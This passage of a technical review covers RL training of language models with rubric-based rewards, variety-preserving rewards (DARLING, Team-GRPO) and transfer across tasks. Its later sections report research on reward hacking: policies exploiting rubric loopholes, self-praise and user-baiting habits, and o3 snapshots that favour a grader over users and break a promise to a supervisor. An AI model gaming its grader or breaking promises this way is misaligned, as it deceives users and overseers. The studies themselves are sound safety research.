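Adding negative criteria addresses the omission more directly, but nobody can list every possible fault. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, check each sentence instead. Their method, FORK, counts a sentence as good only if it is factually correct and helps to meet some criterion. Sentences that serve the same criterion share one credit, so repeating a point doesn't help. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are good, recall $R$ is the usual rubric score, and the reward is

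$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with 80% good sentences that earns half the rubric's points gets 0.62. A padded one with 30% good sentences that earns 60% of the points gets 0.40, although the rubric alone would favour it.

After GRPO with the ordinary rubric reward, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained medical model to the original on only 10.6% of prompts. With FORK, it preferred the trained model on 68.0%. The FORK model's answers were less than half as long, with about the same rubric coverage. FORK also did better overall than adding two general criteria for necessity and correctness, or giving the existing negative criteria more weight.

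The comparison used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, which favour the concise, accurate answers that FORK rewards, but the trained model also stayed ahead of the original under other instructions. FORK suits advice better than poetry because few lines of a good poem are factual claims, and a pause or an aside may not meet any criterion.

### Repairing rubrics before training

A trainer can also look for loopholes in the rubric before the policy exploits them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. If a second model confirms the failure, a third revises the rubric to catch it. This process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checks only the capital, so it accepts an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia.

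On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best competing method. Writing out the flawed answer matters, because asking a model just to describe possible flaws raised accuracy to only 71.7%. When three policies were trained with GRPO on 2,000 real chatbot requests, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some leads were tiny. For example, the newest policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 42.4, against 42.2 for the closest alternative. The paper doesn't track a reference score during training, so the evidence that repair prevents hacking is indirect.

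*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models that write rubrics, using tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. One criterion in a model-written rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

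The attacker succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. Telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence helped only partly. On 45 especially difficult tasks, it lowered the attacker's success rate from 36% to 22% for the best rubric writer and from 67% to 49% for another.

The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, changing that model raised the success rate from 33% to 76%. The first model had agreed with a human rater on 38 of 40 answers, but the rater was one of the benchmark's authors. The rates also come from an attacker that was trying to cheat. In a small test without an attacker, the highest-scoring of five ordinary answers was never dishonest when an honest one was available. This is limited reassurance, because GRPO applies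 much more pressure than choosing among five answers.

### When to stop training

Stopping at the right moment would have helped more than dropout, but finding that moment normally requires expensive reference judges. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric $C$ in the prompt $x$, have the policy write answers $y$, and compare how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

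$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y\mid x) - \ell(y\mid x, C)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Answers written with the rubric are a better target for training, because even the untrained medical model scored 75% with the panel when given the rubric and only 25% without it.

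In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising. For three sizes of medical policy, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points.

However, the gap measures progress towards the rubric, not qualities the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of the medical run, so a trainer relying on it would have continued. But when the panel judged without rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers to those of the policy that run produced.

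A trainer who suspects that a rubric is incomplete therefore needs another signal for when to stop, such as having people compare the new answers with the original model's without seeing the rubric. These comparisons would need to start early, because quality can drop quickly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when a medical policy was retrained with a reward that added up the criteria, its appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

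## Loss of variety when many answers are right

Training can make a policy worse by narrowing what it writes, even when every score is accurate. NoveltyBench measures variety by sampling ten answers to each open-ended request and counting how many differ in meaning. When Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and a reward model, its average fell from 5.28 distinct answers to 2.08, while its win rates on quality benchmarks rose.

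A narrower range of answers does no harm when only one answer is correct, as with the sum of the primes below 20. It also does little harm to a person who wants one good wedding speech. But someone who asks for ten ideas may get the same idea ten times, and if many people ask for a wedding speech, guests may hear the same one at different weddings.

Narrowing is also a problem when a policy should reflect a divided population, such as the 60–40 split over rent caps. Suppose the reward is 1 when an answer suits a randomly chosen person and 0 otherwise. A policy that makes a recommendation 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). One that always makes a recommendation gets 0.6, so training removes the minority's answer.

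### Why equally good answers don't stay equally common

If one kind of answer scores slightly higher than the rest, GRPO keeps favouring it until the others are rare. This can also happen between answers with equal scores. Suppose half of a policy's goldfish poems are bad, 30% are good poems about sunlight and 20% are good poems about a toy castle. A group of eight contains 2.4 good sunlight poems and 1.6 good castle poems on average. Each good poem gets the same advantage, so the sunlight theme gets 1.5 times as much reinforcement in total.

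Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive how this changes the balance between two correct answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\,A^{+}K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is an answer's probability, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A^{+}$ is the advantage of a correct answer and $K$ is the group size. The more common answer's lead grows, and it grows faster as it widens. In a toy experiment with three correct outputs, the one that started slightly ahead ended up with almost all the probability. When all outputs started equal, chance differences in the early samples determined which one came to dominate. A rare answer also has little chance to recover because it is seldom sampled. If castle poems fall to 1% of the output, only about 8% of groups of eight contain one.

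The reward does not correct this drift, because a policy that writes only good sunlight poems gets the same reward as one that alternates between two good themes. The drift slows once nearly all the poems are good, since groups in which every poem gets the same reward produce no update.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same feedback loop and call collapse inevitable. They argue that a drift penalty only opposes it. Both papers' derivations give each answer its own adjustable parameter, but a language model's answers share parameters, so a real model may drift at quite a different speed.

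One remedy divides an answer's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. If six of eight equally good poems are about sunlight and two are about a castle, each sunlight poem receives a third as much reward as each castle poem. In theory, the model then produces each answer in proportion to its original reward. That works well when answers are equally good, but a poem scored 4 out of 10 would still appear half as often as one scored 8.

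### DARLING: quality multiplied by difference

Li and colleagues' DARLING keeps more of the pressure for quality. A classifier trained on human annotations decides whether two answers mean the same thing. The reward is

$$r_i = \text{quality}_i \times \text{share of the other answers that differ from answer } i,$$

with the second factor scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", and the other two are unlike any other joke in the group. The repeated jokes each differ from two of the three others, so they keep 2/3 of their quality score, while the unusual ones keep all of it. A repeated joke worth 8 would earn 5.3 and an unusual one worth 7 would earn 7.

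The researchers trained a small and a large Llama model on the same chatbot requests as in their test of standard-deviation scaling. The creative-writing rating comes from comparisons between models:

| Model and training | Distinct answers out of 10 | AlpacaEval | Creative-writing rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, before | 5.28 | 31.9 | 636 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7 | 659 |
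| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 | 905 |
| 70 billion parameters, before | 2.95 | 44.6 | 737 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3 | 1261 |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4 | 1531 |

DARLING improved both variety and quality. Part of the quality gain comes from dropping standard-deviation scaling, but GRPO trained on quality alone without that scaling still produced only 2.28 distinct answers. Li and colleagues think varied rollouts also help the policy find better answers. On maths problems checked by software, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING had 26.9% accuracy on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. Its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 61.0%, compared with 53.4% for GRPO.

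How the reward measures difference matters more than how it combines difference with quality. Adding the two scores gave 5.23 distinct answers and worked almost as well as multiplying them. Measuring difference by counting four-word phrases that no other answer used gave only 3.59, and in maths the policy exploited this measure by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

More varied answers can also contain unwanted material. When a user asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet and said they didn't need the reasoning, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times before training. After training with DARLING, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but added a long justification every time.

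### How subtracting the group average creates a tournament

DARLING's reward for one answer depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) proves that this changes what GRPO optimises. Ordinarily, subtracting the group's average reward reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update. But when a group contains one poem about a castle and seven about sunlight, the castle poem raises the variety score of each of the other seven. This raises the group's average, which GRPO subtracts from the castle poem's own reward.

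For an answer $y$, let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward it can expect and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that its $K-1$ groupmates can expect when it is present. On average, GRPO reinforces answers according to

$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y), \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With ordinary rewards, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every answer and has no effect. With group-dependent rewards, raising the group's average reward would require $\alpha = 1$, which gives an answer full credit for raising the other answers' rewards. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gives $\alpha = 0$. GRPO's $\alpha$ is negative, which penalises an answer for raising the other answers' rewards and credits it for lowering them. Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament. A trainer might reasonably want a weight of 1 or 0, but there is no obvious reason to want a negative one.

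The effect is clearest with two rollouts. Suppose the reward is $q(1+2d)$, where $q$ is quality and $d$ is 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise. If both answers have quality 0.8, each earns 2.4 when they differ and 0.8 when they are identical. The rewards within each pair are equal, so all the advantages are zero and the bonus for differing does not push the policy toward variety.

If two answers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, their unscaled advantages are ±0.1 when they mean the same thing and ±0.3 when they differ. The bonus therefore pushes the model harder towards the better answer exactly when the answers differ, and a larger bonus makes this worse.

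Larger groups help only partly. Consider a pairwise bonus that is added to quality and is the same for both members of a pair. An answer's difference from the others raises its own reward by some amount and theirs by the same total, so the group's reward counts it twice. GRPO counts it $1-1/(K-1)$ times. The share that survives is

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)},$$

which is 0 with two rollouts, 1/3 with four and 3/7 with eight. It never reaches one half.

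Win rates within a group have a fixed total. When a judge compares all pairs of eight poems, there are always 28 wins, so one poem can gain a win only if another loses one. With $K$ rollouts, GRPO multiplies the weight of this reward by $K/(K-1)$, which is 2 for two rollouts and 8/7 for eight. This is harmless if the win rate is the only reward, because it just lengthens the step. But if a trainer adds the win rate to a separate accuracy score, the win rate gets more weight than the trainer chose. Win rates also don't protect variety, because training still favours sunlight poems if they win slightly more than half their comparisons with castle poems.

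### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, compares the group's rewards with and without each answer. If $R(\mathcal{G})$ is the total reward of the whole group and $R(\mathcal{G}\setminus y_k)$ is the total after removing answer $k$ and recalculating the others' rewards, the advantage is

$$A_k = R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{K}{K-1}R(\mathcal{G}\setminus y_k).$$

This equals $K$ times the change that the answer makes to the group's average reward. Take three sunlight poems and one castle poem, all of quality 0.8, with the same reward as before but with $d$ averaged over the other poems. The castle poem earns 2.4 and each sunlight poem earns 1.33, for an average of 1.6. Without the castle poem the average would be 0.8, so its advantage is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Without one of the sunlight poems the average would be 1.87, so each sunlight poem's advantage is −1.07. These advantages are four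 times those of unscaled GRPO, which are 0.8 and −0.27. A factor of 4/3 only changes the step size, and the remaining factor of 3 restores the variety signal that GRPO loses with four rollouts.

With two rollouts, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with. For each answer, Team-GRPO instead estimates the pair's total reward from the other answer and the rest of the batch, then subtracts that estimate from the actual total. In the earlier example, the total is 4.8 if the two answers differ and 1.6 if they are the same. If the estimate is 3.2, both answers get 1.6 when they differ and −1.6 when they are the same.

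For pairwise measures of difference, this needs only arithmetic on distances the software has already calculated. A judge that assesses the whole set would have to be called $K$ extra times per group.

A trainer can keep GRPO and enlarge the bonus if the bonus is added to quality and is the same for both answers in a pair. With $K$ rollouts, the multiplier is $2(K-1)/(K-2)$, which is 3 for four rollouts and 7/3 for eight. No multiplier works with two rollouts, because the bonus cancels out. DARLING's kind of reward has no exact multiplier either, because the better answer in a pair gains more from being different. In calculations with graded quality, the best multiplier tried achieved 11% of Team-GRPO's result with two rollouts, 89% with four and 96% with eight. A trainer who already uses eight rollouts may therefore gain little by switching to Team-GRPO.

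### Matching a divided population

The first large experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. The reward for an answer was twice the share of real respondents who gave it, minus the share of other answers in its GRPO group that matched it.

With two rollouts, the penalty for agreeing is always the same for both, so it cancels and the more popular answer wins. For the rent question, an answer with a recommendation would get an advantage of 0.2 whenever the other answer lacked one. The table shows how often GRPO should end up making a recommendation, according to the paper's formula, next to the measured errors on 510 survey questions that weren't used in training. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the policy's and people's answer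 shares, and was 0.20 before training:

| Rollouts per question | Recommendations if 60% want one (theory) | Survey error, GRPO | Survey error, Team-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 73% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With two rollouts, GRPO made the model much worse at representing the public than it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's samples gave the same answer. Standard-deviation scaling made no real difference. In theory, even an unlimited number of rollouts would leave recommendations at 70% in the rent example.

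Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had already found a remedy for this particular task. They note that scoring a whole group on how well it matches the target gives every rollout the same reward, and so no advantage. Their reward for each rollout is instead

$$2\,(\text{target share of its answer} - \text{share of the other rollouts that gave it}).$$

This doubles the penalty for agreeing, which is close to the factor of 7/3 needed with eight rollouts. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as Team-GRPO with eight rollouts (0.07) and slightly worse with four (0.10). Subtracting the group's average still pushes the policy towards fewer answers, but less so as the group grows, and Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64.

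### Variety in open-ended answers

Gao and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on 4,000 chatbot requests, using the reward $q(1+2D)$, where $D$ is an answer's average distance in meaning from its groupmates. They then tested it on 400 NoveltyBench prompts. Utility adds up the quality of the distinct answers among ten, with later ones counting for less:

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of first answer |
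| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 rollouts | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs. Team-GRPO also scored higher on variety and utility when judged by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which played no part in the training. But GRPO's first answer was better in every comparison, so a user who reads only one reply would be slightly worse off with Team-GRPO.

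When asked for the single best icebreaker question, the model trained by GRPO with two rollouts gave the same question eight times out of ten, while the Team-GRPO model gave seven distinct questions. When asked for the best first phone for a teenager, the Team-GRPO model recommended six different phones. This variety is fine if the phones are equally good, but the variety score would also rise if some of them were worse.

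GRPO lost variety here even with eight rollouts, whereas DARLING preserved it with the same group size. One possible reason is that this reward still gives a duplicate its full quality score, while DARLING's gives zero to an answer that matches all the others. The models and distance measures also differed.

### One person's answer among many

Sometimes the data contain several right answers, but each training example records only one. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) examines recommendation requests on Reddit, such as one for thoughtful science fiction like *Arrival*. An average of 5.3 people replied to each film request, and they rarely named the same titles. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, had the policy write lists of 20 films and rewarded only the titles in one person's reply.

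A good list could therefore score well or badly depending on whose reply the software drew. For a small Qwen model, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in advantages. In 55% of groups, none of the eight lists contained any of that person's films, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

One remedy is to average the reward over the people, so that a film named by two of five gets a reward of 0.4 and a film named by one gets 0.2. If the advantages are scaled by a fixed constant, this removes the noise from the draw without changing the expected update. The other remedy is to accept any film that somebody named, so that both films get a reward of 1. This changes the target, because a film that one person named now counts as much as one that everyone named.

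The researchers chose rewards of 0 or 1 because they limit how much standard-deviation scaling exaggerates small differences between graded scores. If only one of eight lists contains a film that anyone named, averaging and then scaling gives the film the same advantage whether one person in 40 named it or all 40 did.

The ReMaRk method also samples each request equally often, whereas Rank-GRPO samples a request once for each person who replied. Across ten combinations of model and dataset (films, books and music), ReMaRk needed 25–53% as many steps to match the validation score that Rank-GRPO reached after 2,000. At 2,000 steps, ReMaRk's lists contained 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points more of the titles that people had named. This lead mostly shrank with longer training, so the main benefit is faster training.

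The choice between the remedies mattered less than the theory suggested. In three pairs of runs on the small Qwen model, averaging did as well as accepting any answer, as long as the trainers controlled list length. Without that control, averaging became unstable on a Llama model. Most of the gain came from using everyone's replies together.

Neither remedy would preserve both sides of the rent question. Averaging gives a recommendation a reward of 0.6 and its absence 0.4, so training favours the majority's answer. Accepting any answer gives both a reward of 1, so the policy can still drift towards either. Variety also fell in the film results. Across all validation requests, the small model recommended 5,158 different films before reinforcement learning, 3,566 after Rank-GRPO and 3,516 after ReMaRk.

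## Whether the training carries over to other tasks

Someone who trains a model to write good wedding speeches may hope that it also writes better eulogies, and won't want it to get worse at arithmetic. The model may learn a skill that also helps with eulogies, such as choosing one story that shows what a person was like. It may instead learn a habit that judges like, such as closing with praise for the audience, and use it in eulogies too. Both raise a judge's scores. Testing on less similar tasks isn't enough to distinguish the skill from the habit, because a habit can spread just as far, so it matters who or what scores the test.

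### New prompts of the same kind

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. A language model extracted each research goal from a published paper, along with ten criteria for a good plan. A frozen copy of the starting model judged the plans, and counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. A plan longer than 750 words lost one point, the same amount it could earn by meeting every criterion.

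Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 new goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes for each assessment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 for the original model's. All three agreed on 33 goals, and preferred the trained model's plan on 31 of them. This split is about what we would expect if each expert independently preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time (34 goals for it and 3 against), so it doesn't indicate a stronger preference than the 70% figure.

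The experts rated the trained model's plans better in 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the requirements, 72.5% on soundness and 73.4% on likely results, but in only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. These ratings are good evidence of skill, because people judged the plans and the original model's plans almost always fitted the same word limit. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only predicting which would lead to better results.

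The outcome also depended on when training stopped. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, and later plans contained unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100. The training judge also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less economical, and the experts' low marks for feasibility support Claude's ratings. Without a check against a stronger judge, results can fall even on closely related prompts, as they did on HealthBench for the medical policy trained with a weak judge.

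### A new answer format

Skills carry over less reliably when the format changes. In the personalisation experiments, training on answer keys alone produced much worse written replies than training on both formats. Practice at choosing between answers only modestly improved the Baidu policies' writing.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, provide evidence on transfer in the other direction, from written replies to multiple choice. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach small Llama and Qwen models to write out their reasoning before replying. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 real chatbot requests, with eight rollouts per request and a reward model that scored only the reply.

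For one Llama model, accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed during GRPO (61.1% to 61.7%). It fell to 47.7% with a newer reward model, and to 50.7% with the original reward model and a different set of requests. The model probably hadn't forgotten that many facts, because its score on PopQA, which asks factual questions without giving options, rose by about 3 points in both of these runs. It may instead have become worse at answering multiple-choice questions. The paper concludes that a strong reward model can preserve performance outside chat, but accuracy fell with the newer reward model, which was the stronger of the two.

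### A new subject

Goel and colleagues also trained separate models on goals from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative fields. The medical model scored 15% higher than the starting model on machine-learning goals and 17.5% higher on preprint goals, where it even outscored the model trained on preprints.

These scores came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, none of which gave rewards during training. But they used the same rubric format and seven guidelines as the training judge, and the same model had written the criteria in every field. When the three judges compared machine-learning plans using the experts' instructions, their majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

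In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy, about half of the improvement came without goal-specific criteria. Claude judged that the policy's plans met 12.0% of the criteria before training, 20.9% after training on general guidelines alone, and 29.7% after training on both the guidelines and goal-specific criteria. Learning to justify each step would help in any field, but adding details that merely look specific could also raise scores across fields. No medical experts compared the plans, so it is unclear how much of the transfer between subjects was skill.

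### General abilities

Bhaskar and colleagues included tests that software can check, where a pleasing style doesn't help. The table follows one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, through both stages of training. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100:

| Test | Scored by | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildBench (chat) | Judge with a rubric | −7.0 | 14.3 | 50.4 |
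| AlpacaEval (chat) | Judge, adjusted for length | 32.1 | 34.5 | 58.7 |
| Creative writing | Judge | 55.0 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | Answer key | 70.0 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | Answer key | 45.2 | 40.6 | 45.2 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Answer key | 13.3 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | Exact checks | 75.6 | 72.3 | 57.1 |

GRPO greatly improved chat scores but did little for knowledge or puzzles, and it made the model worse at following exact instructions, such as writing without commas. IFEval scores fell by 6 to 20 points during GRPO in all four models that reasoned before replying. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which has difficulty detecting whether a reply follows such instructions. The drift penalty was also very weak (its coefficient was 0.001), so it did little to protect abilities that the reward did not measure. Not every GRPO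 run causes such losses. P-GRPO's personalised models, for example, kept nearly all of their MMLU scores.

Supervised fine-tuning caused some of the forgetting. A Qwen model's MATH-500 score fell from 74.6% to 62.6% during that stage, then rose to 65.0% during GRPO. Someone who compared only the original and final models would wrongly attribute the loss to GRPO.

In another experiment, the researchers started from a fine-tuned Llama model and ran GRPO for 120 steps on chat, on maths or on an equal mixture:

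| GRPO prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Maths | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Half chat, half maths | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Hardly anything carried over in either direction. The mixture kept most of the maths gain and most of the WildBench gain, but less than half of the AlpacaEval gain.

Chat training carried over to maths better in a version of the model that replied without reasoning first. It raised that version's maths score from 13.0% to 18.8%, about two thirds of the improvement from training on maths itself, which raised the score to 21.5%. This may be because the reward model gives higher scores to replies that show their working, and this version could do its working only in the reply. If so, learning to show its working for chat also made it better at maths.

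### What the chat judges may have rewarded

The same training also carried less useful habits over to other tasks. The reasoning Llama model's replies grew by an average of 170 words on AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts, which it had not trained on. The share of replies containing self-praise, such as announcing a comprehensive response, rose by 22 percentage points, and the share that ended by baiting the user to continue rose by 23. AlpacaEval's length adjustment doesn't correct for self-praise or baiting.

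To check the automated scores, Bhaskar and colleagues ranked replies to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the reasoning model to the version trained without reasoning on 62% of prompts, but with only 50 prompts, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. They also compared both with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model without this training. In the automated scores, the trained model without reasoning had beaten Llama by 17 points on WildBench and by 5 on AlpacaEval, but the researchers preferred Llama's replies to that model's on 60% of prompts. The sample is too small to show that the automated judges were wrong. The ranking left out the models from before GRPO, so it doesn't directly test whether GRPO improved them.

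### Habits that spread under a correct reward

Habits can spread even when the reward is accurate, simply because they tend to accompany good answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer shows a habit and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The share of answers with the habit, $T$, then changes by

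$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

which biologists know as part of the Price equation for evolution under natural selection. Suppose 20% of wedding speeches quote a poet, and these speeches tend to be better for other reasons. If an update makes them 1.5 times as common overall, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and their share rises to 30%, although nothing in the reward mentions poets.

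The researchers trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied across runs from 10% to 90%. The researchers measured how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model, and the formula's running total closely matched the changes. The reward was always accurate here, so a more accurate judge would not by itself prevent hitchhiking.

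The formula needs the probabilities from after the update, so it is more useful for explaining a change than for forecasting it. To forecast a behaviour's spread, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) multiplies the behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning by its average advantage, much as the exposure measure does for exploits. This product predicted the spread more accurately than the starting frequency alone.

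### Lasting dispositions

Training might also change what a model tends to do across many kinds of task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tested whether models act on what they believe their grader (any automated process that scores their answers) rewards. The tests used snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

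A model that serves its users and one that tries to please its grader behave alike when both want the same thing. The researchers therefore created a conflict by fine-tuning copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. Another learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

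$$\operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader prefers double}} - \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{users prefer double}}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader more than the users.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, this measure rose between the early and late snapshots whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. It changed much less when two of those three conflicted with each other, so the models had not just become more responsive to everything in the documents. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some longer ones.

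The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. When the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. When they stated the opposite, the rate was 9%. For the early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. On the scale above, the gap between the two rates grew from about 0.7 in the early snapshot to 4.2 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

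These results may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published snapshots from before and after training with checkable rewards.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for why such traits spread. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose training has room for 1,000 groups. A strategy that works on every task gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets about 100 chances if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 if there are 100 kinds. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simpler model, also concludes that enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate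 even if it starts out rarer.

If the prediction holds for subjective tasks, adding poems and advice to a training run on wedding speeches would discourage tricks that work only in speeches. But if the same judge scored all the tasks, training on the mixture would also encourage the model to write whatever that judge likes.

### Whether reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour

Højmark and colleagues applied their test to two models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. On one choice of coding style, the paired copies differed by an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour for a hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the difference was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. Learning to hack made both models more sensitive to a grader's supposed preferences. The paper also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025),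 who found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Training instructions that present the hack as intended behaviour can partly prevent this.

The tests by Højmark and colleagues used coding tasks and honesty dilemmas, so they don't show that a policy will become dishonest on other tasks if it learns to flatter a judge of wedding speeches. Flattery is also a less obvious violation than cheating on a test, since some users want it.

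Good behaviour can also spread to other tasks. OpenAI trained a model on realistic, open-ended conversations about subjects such as health, education and law, designed to test traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure. The training improved results on several other alignment benchmarks. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the main result on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO. The gains extended to subjects outside the training data, and the model became less likely to behave badly when assigned a hostile persona. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data were not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

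### How to test for skill

To test whether training on wedding speeches improves eulogies, a trainer should compare the original model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the final policy on the same requests. The judges should come from a different model family than the training judge, and their instructions should not reuse its rubric. In the tests on new subjects, Goel and colleagues' jury came from outside the training judge's model family, but its instructions reused the training rubric. Using more than one outside judge also helps, because a single one may share the training judge's preferences.

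People should compare the eulogies without knowing which model wrote them. If readers truly prefer the new eulogies 60% of the time, a trainer needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Readers should also be able to choose the old version and say why, as the research experts did when they marked the trained model down for feasibility.

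The comparison also needs a separate control for length. The trainer can give both models the same word limit and compare eulogies of similar length, since with a limit alone, one model could still write 200 words and the other 700. Adjusting for length statistically takes less effort, but it can't show whether the extra words were useful.

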